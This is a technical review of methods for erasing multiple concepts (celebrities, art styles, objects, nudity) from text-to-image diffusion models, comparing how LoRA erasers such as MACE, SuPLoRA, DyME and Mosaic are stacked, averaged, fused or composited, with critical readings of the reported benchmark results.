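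However, SPM's advantage comes mostly from its low starting point. Going from one erased character to three raises Pikachu's FID by 78% with SPM and by 90% with ESD. For the legislator, who has no obvious connection to the cartoon characters, the FID nearly triples with SPM and rises by a third with ESD. If the trend continued, SPM could lose much of its lead when erasing many concepts, but three data points are too few to extrapolate from.

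Snoopy stays erased when SPMs for other characters are added to his. CLIP assigns slightly more of the Snoopy images to the surrogate, as one would expect if the erasers for similar characters also suppress Snoopy. With ESD, the share assigned to the surrogate falls from 77.62% to 60.38% as more characters are erased, so the erasure of Snoopy seems to weaken.

These results include the gate, so three SPM files in an ordinary LoRA program would probably do more damage.

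In a second test, Lyu and colleagues erased two paintings, Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. With both SPMs loaded, the copy-detection scores were 0.07 for the *Wave* and 0.08 for *The Starry Night*, compared with 0.04 and 0.09 when each SPM was used alone. Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* stayed at 0.98. Monet's *Water Lilies* scored 0.89, slightly below the 0.91 and 0.94 it scored with the single SPMs. The two SPMs barely interfered with each other, but other works by Hokusai and Van Gogh, the neighbours most vulnerable to erasure, were tested only with one SPM at a time.

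Lyu and colleagues also erased up to 20 Disney characters, including Mickey, Minnie, Simba and Woody, but they show only sample images. They consider the images with 20 SPMs quite robust, whereas ESD's drift towards similar empty backgrounds. Their estimate of the time saved assumes 20 erasers per model, far more than their scores cover. With that many erasers, the gate may not be enough to protect unrelated prompts. If an unrelated prompt had a CLIP similarity of only 0.2 to each of 20 names, the strengths would add up to 4, the same as four erasers at full strength.

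### Averaging the updates

The test with six erasers comes from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026). Their method, HiRM, leaves the image network alone and normally retrains only the first block of the text encoder. This moves the encoder's final output for a target such as "Van Gogh" towards random vectors or the vectors for a broader term such as "painting". To erase six painting styles at once, they trained a LoRA for each style and averaged the weights.

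The experiments used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 60 painting styles with 20 kinds of object. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images generated for the target styles that a classifier no longer assigns to those styles. In-domain accuracy is the share of images in other styles that the classifier still recognises, and cross-domain accuracy is the same measure for objects.

Averaging six style erasers gave an unlearning accuracy of 88.33%, so the classifier still found the target style in about one image in nine. In-domain accuracy was 65.56%, so more than a third of the images in other styles no longer had a recognisable style. Objects were almost unaffected, with a cross-domain accuracy of 98.80%. When HiRM erased one style at a time, its two versions had unlearning accuracies of 95.50% and 96.20% and in-domain accuracies of 89.31% and 92.67%.

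Lee and colleagues blame the loss of other styles on plain averaging and expect more careful merging to reduce it. They may be right, but the two-eraser example doesn't explain the loss, because averaging in a single linear layer can't change a neighbour more than the erasers do on average when used alone. The cause may be the 11 blocks after the edited one, which don't respond linearly, or the LoRAs themselves, since the single-style results come from HiRM's usual training without LoRA. Scoring each of the six LoRAs alone would help separate these explanations.

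Averaging is also used in newer generators that process text and image as one sequence. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give each of N erasers a weight of 1/N. They warn that weights adding up to more than one often lead to "over-erasure", meaning visible artefacts or the loss of unrelated concepts. They show the merged erasers' results only in sample images.

The argument rests partly on the claim that updates for different concepts are nearly orthogonal, meaning they have little in common. In the two-eraser example, this would be a reason to add the updates at full strength, because averaging would weaken each eraser without preventing any overshoot. The warning could still be justified, because the sum of nine orthogonal updates of equal size is three times as large as any one of them, and a change of that size may push the network into states it can't denoise properly.

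How much an average weakens each eraser depends on how far that eraser steers away from its target at full strength. Jiang and colleagues train with η = 2. Write d again for the direction in which the target's name shifts the prediction. On the same assumption of a proportional response as in the LECO example, an eraser at strength α leaves

ε_θ(empty) + (1 − 3α) · d

If the erasers don't overlap, averaging two of them makes the factor in brackets −0.5, so the model still steers away from each target. With three, the factor is 0, and the names have no effect. With six, it is 0.5, so half of each name's usual influence returns. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that success with two or three averaged erasers is weak evidence that six or more will work. Training with a larger η would compensate, but could damage images whenever someone uses one of the erasers alone.

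### Erasers for different kinds of concept

An object and a style should have less in common than two cartoon characters, so they should be easier to combine. Polowczyk and colleagues combined one object eraser and one style eraser by adding their LoRA weights, each scaled by its own factor, and show sample images of the result. Their gate, UnGuide, sets only one value of w for each prompt, so if it controlled the combined LoRA, a prompt that named only the object would also switch on the style eraser.

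Lyu and colleagues show similar samples for a prompt that names two targets, a comic of Snoopy with the caption "Sailing out of the sea". The original model draws several comic panels. With the SPM for "comic", it draws Snoopy in a single panel, still in a cartoon style. Adding the SPM for "Snoopy" removes both the dog and the comic style, leaving only the sea scene. Both erasers evidently work on the same prompt, but these samples and those from UnGuide don't show how often that happens.

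Erasers can interfere even when they share no weights. Lee and colleagues combined a HiRM text encoder that erases nudity with an image network from which another method, SPEED, had erased 50 celebrities. The erased celebrities stayed erased, with 3.64% of their images still recognisable compared with 3.46% for SPEED alone. But recognition of the celebrities to be preserved fell from 88.48% to 79.30%, a loss of about one in ten of the previously recognisable faces, which Lee and colleagues call a marginal compromise. A likely reason is that SPEED protects other concepts using the original encoder's vectors, which HiRM alters. HiRM might also damage faces by itself, and testing its encoder with the original image network would show whether it does.

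Combining two erasers for the same concept can work better than using either alone. On Flux, one set of adversarial prompts produced nudity in 41.05% of cases after erasure with ESD, 37.89% with HiRM, and 12.63% with both. If the two methods failed independently, about 15.6% of the prompts would get past both, so each seems to stop many of the prompts that the other misses. On another set of adversarial prompts, however, adding HiRM to Concept Ablation raised the attack success rate from 3.20% to 4.40%.

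## Fusing many erasers into one set of weights

A provider with a fixed list of unwanted concepts can train one eraser for each, resolve the conflicts between them once, and release a single altered checkpoint. Generating an image takes no longer than before, because the fused matrices are the same size as the originals. With a hundred separate SPMs, it would take about six times as long. The erasers are also part of the checkpoint, so nobody can forget to load them.

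In MACE, presented at CVPR in 2024, Lu and colleagues train each eraser alone and then combine them with a formula. The provider could instead fine-tune one model on the whole list, but they argue that fine-tuning on one concept after another makes the model forget things it should keep, and that fine-tuning on all of them in parallel lets the concepts interfere with one another.

### How MACE trains its erasers

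MACE changes only W_K and W_V, the two cross-attention matrices applied to the text vectors. Its first stage deals with the words around the target's name. Stable Diffusion's text encoder computes each word's vector from that word and the ones before it, so in "an airplane above a lake" the vector for "lake" also carries information about airplanes. These traces can be strong. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the end-of-prompt marker's vector, the model still generated a puppy.

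The program therefore adjusts each matrix W so that the surrounding words produce the response they would have produced in a harmless prompt, such as "the sky above a lake". Let eᵢ be the vector of a surrounding word in the target prompt, eᵢ′ the vector of the same word in the harmless prompt, and pⱼ the vectors from everyday captions. The new matrix W′ minimises

Σᵢ ‖W′eᵢ − Weᵢ′‖² + λ₁ · Σⱼ ‖W′pⱼ − Wpⱼ‖²

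The first sum removes the traces, and the second keeps the response to everyday captions close to what it was. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly, without any training:

W′ = W · (Σᵢ eᵢ′eᵢᵀ + λ₁ Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ) · (Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ + λ₁ Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The sums over the captions don't depend on the target, so the program computes them once and reuses them.

The second stage deals with the name itself and trains one LoRA per concept. The original model draws eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation program, Grounded-SAM, marks the region that shows it. After adding noise to a picture, the program records how much attention each image patch pays to the words of the target's name. The LoRA learns to reduce

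Σ ‖a_{w,l} ⊙ M‖²

where a_{w,l} is the attention map for word w in layer l, and M is a mask that is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside. For celebrities, styles and objects, the LoRA has rank 1 and trains for only 50 steps.

Most of the training uses timesteps between 200 and 400, after a face has become recognizable as a particular person, so that an eraser for Bill Clinton doesn't also damage images of Bill Murray. Lu and colleagues say the gain from this is small when the list is short or the names have nothing in common.

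### The fusion objective

The obvious way to combine q LoRAs is to average them, which gives W′ + (1/q) · Σᵢ ΔWᵢ, where ΔWᵢ is the update from LoRA i. MACE instead looks for the matrix W* that minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖W*eᵢⱼ − (W′ + ΔWᵢ)eᵢⱼ‖² + λ₂ · Σⱼ ‖W*pⱼ − Wpⱼ‖²

Here eᵢⱼ is the j-th text vector for target concept i. This is another least-squares problem, and a similar formula solves it.

With 100 averaged LoRAs, a prompt about Bill Clinton gets 1% of his own correction and 1% of each of the other 99. Under the fusion objective, W* should instead map Clinton's text vectors to the outputs they would get with his LoRA alone, at full strength. The objective does not include that LoRA's effect on Tom Cruise's vectors, so this side effect need not carry over. For the two overlapping erasers in the earlier example, minimizing the first sum alone can remove each target exactly once, as the joint projection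 does.

The second sum instead pulls the solution towards the original matrix. There are so many everyday captions that their vectors almost certainly span all 768 dimensions of the text space. Only the original matrix would preserve all of them exactly, and it erases nothing. Fusion is therefore always a compromise between erasing the concepts and preserving the captions, and λ₂ sets the balance.

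Finding a good value seems to take some trial and error. For single objects, Lu and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.1 for trucks, 0.4 for frogs, and 1,000 for airplanes, cats and ships. For celebrities, they add a list of people to preserve and raise its weight from 0.8 when erasing one celebrity to 20 when erasing 100. They don't give a rule for choosing these numbers, so a provider erasing a new kind of concept would have to search for them.

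### Results with up to 100 concepts

In the largest tests in the 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities or 100 artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the results of the celebrity test as they added one component at a time. They used the GIPHY detector to check 2,500 images of the erased celebrities and 2,500 of the preserved ones.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Preserved celebrities recognised |
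|---|---|---|
| Unerased model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| First stage only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| With LoRAs, averaged | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| With LoRAs, fused by least squares | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| The same, trained on late timesteps (full MACE) | 4.31% | 84.56% |

In Lu and colleagues' own results, the averaged LoRAs erased almost everyone, including about two thirds of the people the model should have kept, which contradicts their claim that averaging weakens erasure. This is surprising if each of the 100 LoRAs ran at 1% of its strength. A likely explanation is that the LoRAs have much in common, since all of them weaken attention to a famous person's name. Averaging shrinks whatever is particular to one person, such as Bill Clinton, to 1%, but it leaves the common part at full strength, which produces an eraser for celebrities in general.

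Least-squares fusion raised the share of preserved celebrities that the detector recognised from 32.16% to 61.78%. Training on late timesteps raised it by another 23 points and also improved erasure. The paper doesn't test averaged LoRAs with late-timestep training, so it is unclear how much the fusion formula contributes to the full method's results.

The 84.56% comes from testing 100 preserved celebrities whose names also went into the formula as a list to protect. The figure therefore applies to people the provider thought of in advance, and celebrities who were neither erased nor on that list may have fared worse.

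Another comparison varies which matrices the LoRAs change. A layer's attention map depends on its keys, not its values, so changing W_V can lower attention only indirectly, by changing what later layers receive. LoRAs for W_V alone left 0.77% of the erased celebrities recognisable but only 38.65% of the preserved ones. With W_K alone, the figures were 12.72% and 80.54%. Changing both matrices balanced erasure and preservation better than changing either alone.

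When MACE erased 100 artists' styles, the CLIP score for those artists fell from 29.63 to 22.59, while the score for 100 other artists fell only from 28.90 to 28.58. UCE erased slightly more (21.31) but degraded everyday images far more, with an FID of 77.72 compared with MACE's 12.71. ESD-x lowered the scores of the erased artists and the other artists to similar levels, 20.89 and 21.21.

When MACE erased single objects, CLIP recognised the erased class in 8.49% of the images on average, its synonyms in 10.53% and the other classes in 97.35%. The UnGuide paper reports some of MACE's results incorrectly, but these original figures still support its claim of a roughly two-point lead over MACE.

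*ACE* (2025) still called MACE the state of the art a year later, but other methods have since outperformed it. In Wójcik and colleagues' test on 100 celebrities, their hypernetwork erased more and preserved more than MACE did. Lu and colleagues found that MACE's balance between erasure and preservation worsened as the number of celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and they warn that thousands of concepts could be too many.

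### SuPLoRA: one eraser for each group of concepts

Erasing many celebrities from a model may also weaken its ability to draw people. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li et al., AAAI 2026) addresses this with SuPLoRA. The method groups the target concepts by CLIP similarity and uses a language model to name a parent concept for each group. Jays, macaws and bald eagles go under "bird", and all the celebrities go under "person". Each group shares one LoRA, which is designed to leave the parent concept intact.

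In an ordinary LoRA, training changes both A and B. SuPLoRA fixes A in advance:

1. The program collects the text vectors for descriptions of the parent, such as "bird".
2. It finds their main directions, which span the parent's subspace.
3. It fills the rows of A with directions at right angles to that subspace, then freezes A.
4. Training changes only B, using MACE's attention loss inside the marked region and the ordinary denoising loss outside it.

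For any vector v in the parent's subspace, Av = 0. The correction BAv is then zero too, whatever B has learned.

Tu and colleagues derive the same result from the training steps. If y is the layer's output for input x, and μ the learning rate, a step that changed the full matrix would add ΔW = −μ(∂L/∂y)xᵀ. A step that changes only B adds −μ(∂L/∂y)xᵀAᵀ to B, so the adapted layer changes by

ΔW · AᵀA

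If the rows of A are orthonormal, multiplying by AᵀA keeps only the part of the step that lies in their span. The part it keeps does not affect the parent's subspace.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the layer passes its input on unchanged, "person" is (1, 0), and a celebrity to erase is (0.6, 0.8). A is then (0, 1), and training might produce B = (0, −1). The layer still returns (1, 0) for "person" but now returns (0.6, 0) for the celebrity, the same direction as "person". However, another celebrity at (0.8, 0.6), whom nobody wanted to erase, also becomes (0.8, 0). Real text vectors have many more dimensions that can distinguish two people, but the layer's output is guaranteed to stay the same only for the parent concept, "person".

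The guarantee also doesn't cover the finished model. SuPLoRA fuses its LoRAs with MACE's least-squares method, which doesn't force the fused matrix to stay orthogonal to the parent's subspace. Whether the model retains "bird" after fusion therefore depends on the term that preserves general concepts, and only a test can show whether it does.

### A test that mixes celebrities, objects and nudity

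Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four words for nudity together from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and checked 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects. Before erasure, classifiers recognised the target celebrities in 86.75% of images and the target objects in 97.37%. The nudity column shows the number of NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts. The parent score is the CLIP score for concepts such as "person" and "bird".

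| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Nudity | Preserved celebrities | Preserved objects | Parent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.00% | 1.25% | 59 | 0.50% | 7.63% | 22.05 |
| UCE | 9.87% | 7.81% | 163 | 73.62% | 47.87% | 24.81 |
| SPM | 10.00% | 65.00% | 639 | 78.50% | 63.50% | 26.00 |
| MACE | 6.25% | 9.17% | 158 | 78.50% | 50.63% | 25.51 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.50% | 4.17% | 121 | 83.38% | 65.00% | 26.09 |

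SuPLoRA has the best overall balance between erasing target concepts and preserving others. MACE erases celebrities slightly better, but the gap is only three images out of 240 (eight for each of 30 celebrities). SuPLoRA's lead in preserving objects is much larger, at 14 percentage points, though it still loses about a third of the objects it should keep, while MACE loses nearly half.

Smaller lists show how this damage builds up. The percentages are for the preserved objects and celebrities.

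| Concepts erased | MACE: objects | SuPLoRA: objects | MACE: celebrities | SuPLoRA: celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.87% | 93.38% | 83.87% | 84.63% |
| 20 objects | 79.87% | 82.50% | 81.00% | 83.25% |
| 10 objects and 10 celebrities | 81.25% | 87.00% | 81.62% | 81.63% |
| 20 objects and 20 celebrities | 59.12% | 73.88% | 76.62% | 82.00% |

With ten objects on the list, the two methods are about equal. Adding ten celebrities to the list worsened MACE's result on objects by more than 11 points, although celebrities and objects have little in common. This is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' claim that MACE combines its LoRAs "without mutual interference".

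SuPLoRA's advantage may depend less on making A orthogonal to the parent's subspace than the theory suggests. In a separate comparison, fusing ordinary LoRAs gave a parent score of 25.19. Freezing A at random values raised it to 26.08, and choosing an orthogonal A added only another 0.13, so most of the gain came from training fewer weights. The choice of A helped more with celebrities, where the share preserved rose from 79.12% with ordinary LoRAs to 81.12% with a random A and 83.38% with an orthogonal one. Small differences may not be reliable, because the full method preserved 61.50% of objects in this comparison and 65.00% in the main one.

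Grouping reduced the size of the trained LoRAs from 28.5 MB to 7.11 MB. The saving depends on how many of the listed concepts can share a LoRA. Nine of the 30 objects are birds, but eight others, including the parachute and the totem pole, are alone in their groups and still need a LoRA each. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may erase less effectively when the concepts have little in common.

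They left artists' styles out of the test because Stable Diffusion 1.4 reliably reproduces few beyond famous ones such as Van Gogh's and Monet's. This also weakens MACE's test on 100 styles, since many of its artists are obscure and the model may have reproduced little of their style even before erasure.

### When erasure requests arrive one after another

MACE and SuPLoRA start from a complete list of concepts to erase, but a provider is more likely to receive requests over months or years. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark with 12 successive requests to erase either styles or objects. Each round of fine-tuning the same model with Concept Ablation moved it further from its original weights, and after 12 requests it could no longer generate meaningful images.

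Retraining from the original weights on the whole list avoided most of this damage, but every new request meant repeating all the earlier work. Merging needs only one new training run per request. The program erases each concept from a fresh copy of the original model, keeps only the largest weight changes in each copy, and averages those changes with TIES-merging. The study merges whole fine-tuned models, so its results may not carry over exactly to LoRAs.

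Lee and colleagues compared merging with two other general remedies, penalizing large weight changes and fine-tuning only the most important weights. Merging preserved the most overall. It also beat their own method, which steers each training step away from related concepts, when they used ESD to erase six celebrities from SDXL. On the main benchmark, however, their method was better at preserving concepts of the same kind as the target. Merging shared a weakness with the other general remedies, in that a model asked to erase a style kept objects better than it kept other styles.

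Merging is also harder because erasure can be abrupt. When Lee and colleagues moved gradually from the original weights to those of a model with one concept erased, many concepts stayed fully recognisable for most of the way and then vanished almost at once. Suppose each concept disappears only once at least half of its update is applied. Averaging three updates that have nothing in common would then leave a third of each, and all three concepts would return.

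The updates seem to overlap, since merging worked at all. The study found that two targets with the same surrogate produce very similar updates, so their average stays close to full strength. A provider that relies on averaging might therefore benefit from giving related targets the same surrogate. It would also need to recheck every earlier erasure after each merge.

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) criticises earlier work on successive requests, including the study by Lee and colleagues, for trying to reduce the damage without analysing its causes. That seems too harsh, since Lee and colleagues trace the damage to drifting weights and to similarity between concepts.

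### What a provider gives up by fusing

Suppose a provider has erased an actor's face from its model, but she later licenses her likeness and wants the model to draw her again. The provider could delete her file if it had kept the erasers separate, or subtract her LoRA if it had simply summed them. MACE's fused matrix can't be separated this way, because the matrix inverse in the solution mixes the vectors of all the concepts. Subtracting her LoRA from it would leave some of her erasure in place and disturb other people's.

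The provider has to solve the fusion problem again without her LoRA, which is possible only if it kept the other LoRAs. Strictly speaking, it should also repeat the earlier stages, because the LoRAs were trained on matrices that the first stage had already adjusted for the old list. The computation is modest. Tu and colleagues report that MACE took 20 minutes to train in their test with 64 concepts.

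Distribution and testing are the larger burden. A separate eraser is a small file, while methods that save the whole network need about 3.4 GB in the same test. Anyone who downloaded the previous checkpoint keeps the old list of erased concepts. Every change to the list gives a new compromise between all the concepts, so the provider must retest the old erasures and the preserved concepts along with the new erasure.

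Fusing also applies every eraser to every prompt. Someone who asks for a picture of a parrot gets a model that has also lost 30 celebrities, and erasing them may have made its parrots worse. *DyME* (2025) criticises MACE for this "static" approach, in which interference can grow as more concepts are erased, even though most prompts involve few or none of them.

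## Keeping erasers separate and combining them for each request

A provider can also leave the checkpoint unchanged, keep the erasers as separate files, and load only those each prompt needs. Liu, Zhang and Yuan argue for this in *DyME*. They distinguish the erasure scope, which is every concept the provider must be able to remove, from the erasure subset, which is the concepts it must remove from a particular image. If the scope covers all Disney characters, "a photo of Mickey Mouse" still needs only one eraser, and a picture of a parrot needs none, so the original model generates the parrot however many concepts are in the scope.

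The difficulty moves to the prompts that need several erasers at once.

### Merging, switching and compositing

*Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of using several LoRAs in one picture. The LoRAs it uses add content, such as a character or a piece of clothing.

Merging adds the weight updates together, as in stacking. Switching loads one LoRA at a time and moves to the next after every τ denoising steps. With three LoRAs and τ = 5, the first acts in steps 1 to 5, the second in steps 6 to 10 and the third in steps 11 to 15, and then the cycle repeats. Compositing runs the model separately with each of the k LoRAs at every step and averages the guided predictions:

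ε̃ = (1/k) · Σᵢ [εᵢ(z_t, t) + s · (εᵢ(z_t, c, t) − εᵢ(z_t, t))]

Here εᵢ is the prediction with LoRA i loaded.

For adding content, switching and compositing both work better than merging. Two raters gave switching 3.91 out of 5 for composition, compositing 3.78 and merging 3.14. Later work on content LoRAs tends to favour switching. *Cached Multi-Lora Composition for Multi-Concept Image Generation* (2025) ranks it above compositing, and Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou found it better on three of four average measures in *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (2026).

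That ranking may not hold for erasers. A half-finished picture still contains the character after a character LoRA is switched off for a few steps, but the original model can draw the target whenever its eraser is off. With five erasers and τ = 5, the fifth doesn't act until step 21. Zhong and colleagues found that the choice of the first LoRA clearly affected the result while the later order hardly mattered, so an eraser late in the order may act too late to remove its target.

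Compositing dilutes each eraser, as averaging the weights does. Suppose each of the k erasers cancels the effect of its own target's name and nothing else. The name still affects the other k − 1 predictions, so it keeps (k − 1)/k of its influence, which is half with two erasers and four fifths with five. To cancel this remaining influence, each eraser would have to steer away from its own target with η = k − 1.

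| Method | What it combines | Model runs per step | Influence a name keeps, if the erasers are perfect and don't overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at full strength | weight updates | 1 | none |
| Switching | nothing, one eraser acts at a time | 1 | none while its eraser is on, all of it otherwise |
| Compositing | predictions | k | (k − 1)/k |

DyME uses compositing.

### DyME's two constraints

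DyME trains one rank-8 LoRA per concept on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using an image without the concept as the target. The LoRAs train together because two extra losses compare them in pairs. Liu and colleagues measured how erasers change the output of the cross-attention layers and found that erasers for similar concepts change it in similar directions. This overlap made the sum of two erasers overshoot in the earlier two-dimensional example.

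The first loss works on these features. Let ΔOᵢ be the change that eraser i makes to a layer's output for a training prompt. The overlap of two erasers is the cosine

cos(i, j) = ⟨ΔOᵢ, ΔOⱼ⟩ / (‖ΔOᵢ‖ · ‖ΔOⱼ‖)

and the loss is the average of cos(i, j) − 1 over pairs of erasers. Lowering it stops two erasers from making the same correction twice. Taken literally, though, this loss is lowest at a cosine of −1, where the two changes point in opposite directions, while orthogonal changes have a cosine of 0. Squaring the cosine would match the stated aim better.

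Training prompts can't cover everything that users will write, so the second loss looks only at the weights. Suppose that the erasers change just the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, which the layer applies last. A patch of the image receives a mixture of word vectors, a, and the original layer turns it into W_O W_V a. Eraser i changes this result by Mᵢa, where

Mᵢ = W_O ΔW_V,ᵢ + ΔW_O,ᵢ W_V + ΔW_O,ᵢ ΔW_V,ᵢ

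The overlap of two erasers on this patch is (Mᵢa) · (Mⱼa) = aᵀMᵢᵀMⱼa. A single number equals its own transpose, so the overlap is also

½ · aᵀ(MᵢᵀMⱼ + MⱼᵀMᵢ)a

If the bracket is zero, the overlap is zero for every possible a, including those from prompts that nobody has tried. The second loss is meant to bring the bracket close to zero. (The published formula has a minus sign that would reward a larger bracket, presumably a slip.)

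The guarantee is narrower than *DyME* claims, because it holds only when both erasers receive the same input a. Suppose, in two dimensions, that M₁ leaves its input unchanged and M₂ rotates it by 90 degrees anticlockwise. The bracket is then zero, and the two changes are at right angles for any shared input. But if the first eraser receives (1, 0) and the second receives (0, −1), both produce (1, 0), so their changes overlap completely. Compositing runs the model separately for each eraser, so the image features, and therefore the mixtures of words, differ from the second adapted layer onwards.

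### How well DyME erases several concepts

In the main test, prompts such as "a photo of the beaver, dolphin, and otter" name two to five classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Liu and colleagues compared DyME with fixed methods trained to erase five concepts. One of these methods, SalUn, retrains the weights that matter most for the concepts. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP still detected at least one target.

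| Method | 2 targets | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SPM | 32.5 | 36.0 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| MACE | 12.0 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| SalUn | 5.5 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| DyME without the two constraints | 40.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| DyME | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

DyME erases best at every size. Its score for preserving other concepts equals the original model's (70.5% for two concepts, compared with 27.5% for MACE) because Liu and colleagues assume that no eraser loads for a harmless prompt, so the original model generates the image. The score therefore doesn't measure how the erasers affect other concepts, but the combined score that *DyME* reports for each method includes this advantage.

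The results of the same tests on two other benchmarks are harder to use. With four and five targets, MACE, SPM and SalUn have exactly the same erasure figures on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished object classes, as on ErasureBench-H, a new benchmark of fictional characters. Six identical pairs are unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

An ablation with two CIFAR-100 targets removed parts of DyME in turn:

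| Version | Images with a target left |
|---|---|
| Neither constraint | 40.0% |
| Constraint on weights only | 34.5% |
| Constraint on features only | 8.5% |
| Both | 2.0% |
| Both, with merging or switching instead of compositing | 53.25% |
| A simpler rule instead, with orthogonal B matrices | 19.0% |

The constraint on features accounts for most of the effect. The figure for merging or switching is an average of the two, so one may have done much better than the other. This matters because a plain sum of orthogonal updates should, in theory, suit erasers well, and it needs only one run of the model.

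Orthogonality alone doesn't explain these results either. Under compositing, some overlap should help, because two erasers that remove the same thing don't dilute each other. The Imagenette results without the constraints fit this account, since its classes have little in common and a target remained in 76.5% of the two-target images, far more than on CIFAR-100. But the constraints reduced this to 3.5%, even though erasers that don't overlap at all should still leave each name half of its influence. The extra losses may also have made the individual erasers stronger. Comparing the size of the updates with and without the constraints would be a simple check.

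Combining very large subsets of erasers remains a problem. ErasureBench-H groups 300 characters into 73 series and 27 brands, and a prompt for a whole brand can require up to 62 erasers. For the largest brands, a character from the brand remained in 51.0% of DyME's images, compared with 4.5% of MACE's. DyME still has the higher combined score because it preserves more, though even the original model passes the preservation test for these brands only 7.5% of the time.

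### Is the comparison with fixed erasure fair?

*DyME* argues against fixed erasure with a second test, in which each prompt names only one target while the erasure scope grows from 5 to 20 classes. MACE's preservation score falls from 78.29% to 14.66% as the scope grows. For DyME, the paper reports a single set of results for all four scope sizes, with a combined score of 90.82%, and describes performance as essentially unchanged. But joint training with more erasers could change each eraser, so the larger scopes need to be measured separately.

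MACE does worse here than in Tu and colleagues' test, where it preserved about 80% of other objects after erasing 20. Liu and colleagues ran the older methods with default settings, although MACE needs different weights for different targets. The two tests also use different classes, so tuning may account for only part of the gap.

Classifying SPM as a fixed method is also debatable, since its erasers are separate files that a provider could load on demand. With 20 SPMs loaded, the average combined score is about 65. If only the relevant SPM were loaded, preservation would equal the original model's 90.52%. If a single SPM also erases about as well as it did in the test with five, the combined score would be about 88, three points below DyME's. Most of DyME's lead on single-target prompts therefore seems to come from loading on demand, and its special training matters more when several erasers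 have to act together.

### Mosaic: a different eraser for each region

*MOSAIC* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids averaging by giving each part of the picture its own eraser. It works with Flux, which predicts a vector field, whereas Stable Diffusion predicts noise. The field gives the direction in which the sampler moves each patch of the latent grid. Ko and colleagues found that an eraser for Mario changes the field mainly where Mario appears, especially in the early and middle steps.

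At each step, Mosaic runs the original model and every loaded eraser, then makes a mask for each eraser:

1. For each patch, it computes Dᵢ = ‖v_original − vᵢ‖, the difference between the original field and the field with eraser i.
2. It rescales Dᵢ so that the smallest value in the picture becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. This gives Mᵢ.
3. It computes the eraser's share of all the differences at that patch, rᵢ = Dᵢ / Σⱼ Dⱼ.
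4. If rᵢ · Mᵢ is at least 0.07, the patch uses the field of eraser i. Patches that no eraser claims keep the original field.

In a picture of Mario and a polar bear, each eraser's differences might range from 0 to 10. On a patch of Mario's cap, the differences might be 8 for the Mario eraser and 2 for the bear eraser. The products are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so only the Mario eraser acts there. On a patch of sky, where both differences are 0.5, each product is 0.025 and the original field stays. Where the two figures touch, both differences might be 6, so both erasers act on the patch. The published formula then adds two complete fields, which would move the patch about twice as far as intended. Ko and colleagues don't discuss this case.

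They tested Mosaic on CoME-Bench, their own set of about 28,000 prompts that each place two or three characters or objects in one scene. One baseline takes LoRAs from EraseAnything, an eraser for Flux, and averages them into a single adapter that acts on the whole image, as Jiang and colleagues recommend. Another adapts MACE's least-squares fusion to Flux. A vision-language model judged whether the targets were gone, and the table gives the success rates.

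| Targets in the scene | Mosaic | MACE-style fusion | One averaged adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | 55.2% | 29.2% | 4.0% |
| A character and an object | 34.2% | 20.9% | 2.9% |
| Two objects | 23.7% | 13.5% | 1.3% |
| Three characters | 24.8% | 22.9% | 2.6% |
| Two characters and an object | 23.5% | 21.9% | 1.0% |
| A character and two objects | 13.7% | 15.2% | 0.5% |
| Three objects | 7.7% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

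Averaging just two erasers almost completely disables them. Mosaic does far better with two targets, but with three it performs about as well as fusion. It still keeps more of the rest of the scene. In pictures of two characters, Mosaic preserved 92.5% of the other elements, compared with 81.2% for fusion.

The success rates are low partly because some erasers are weak on their own. Used alone, the LoRA for Luigi succeeded in 100% of images, the one for Mickey Mouse in 46.8% and the one for wolves in 16.3%. If two character erasers worked independently, both would succeed in about 82% of scenes, averaged over all pairs. Mosaic's rate is 55.2%, so combining the erasers also lowers success considerably.

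Masks also limit what Mosaic can erase. A painting style covers the whole picture, so it has no separate region to mask, and Ko and colleagues say the method doesn't naturally extend to styles.

### Someone has to choose the erasers

Both papers assume the erasers have already been chosen, and neither tests a selector, a program that would read a prompt and decide which ones to load. DyME's workflow starts from a subset that the user specifies, and its test prompts name every target. Mosaic and the methods it is compared with are also given the list of targets in each scene.

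If the selector misses a prompt, the prompt goes to a model with no eraser at all. In DyME's test with two targets, the original model drew at least one of them in 98.5% of images, compared with 12.0% for MACE and 2.0% for DyME. If the selector missed more than 10.4% of such prompts, DyME would fail more often overall than MACE's fixed model.

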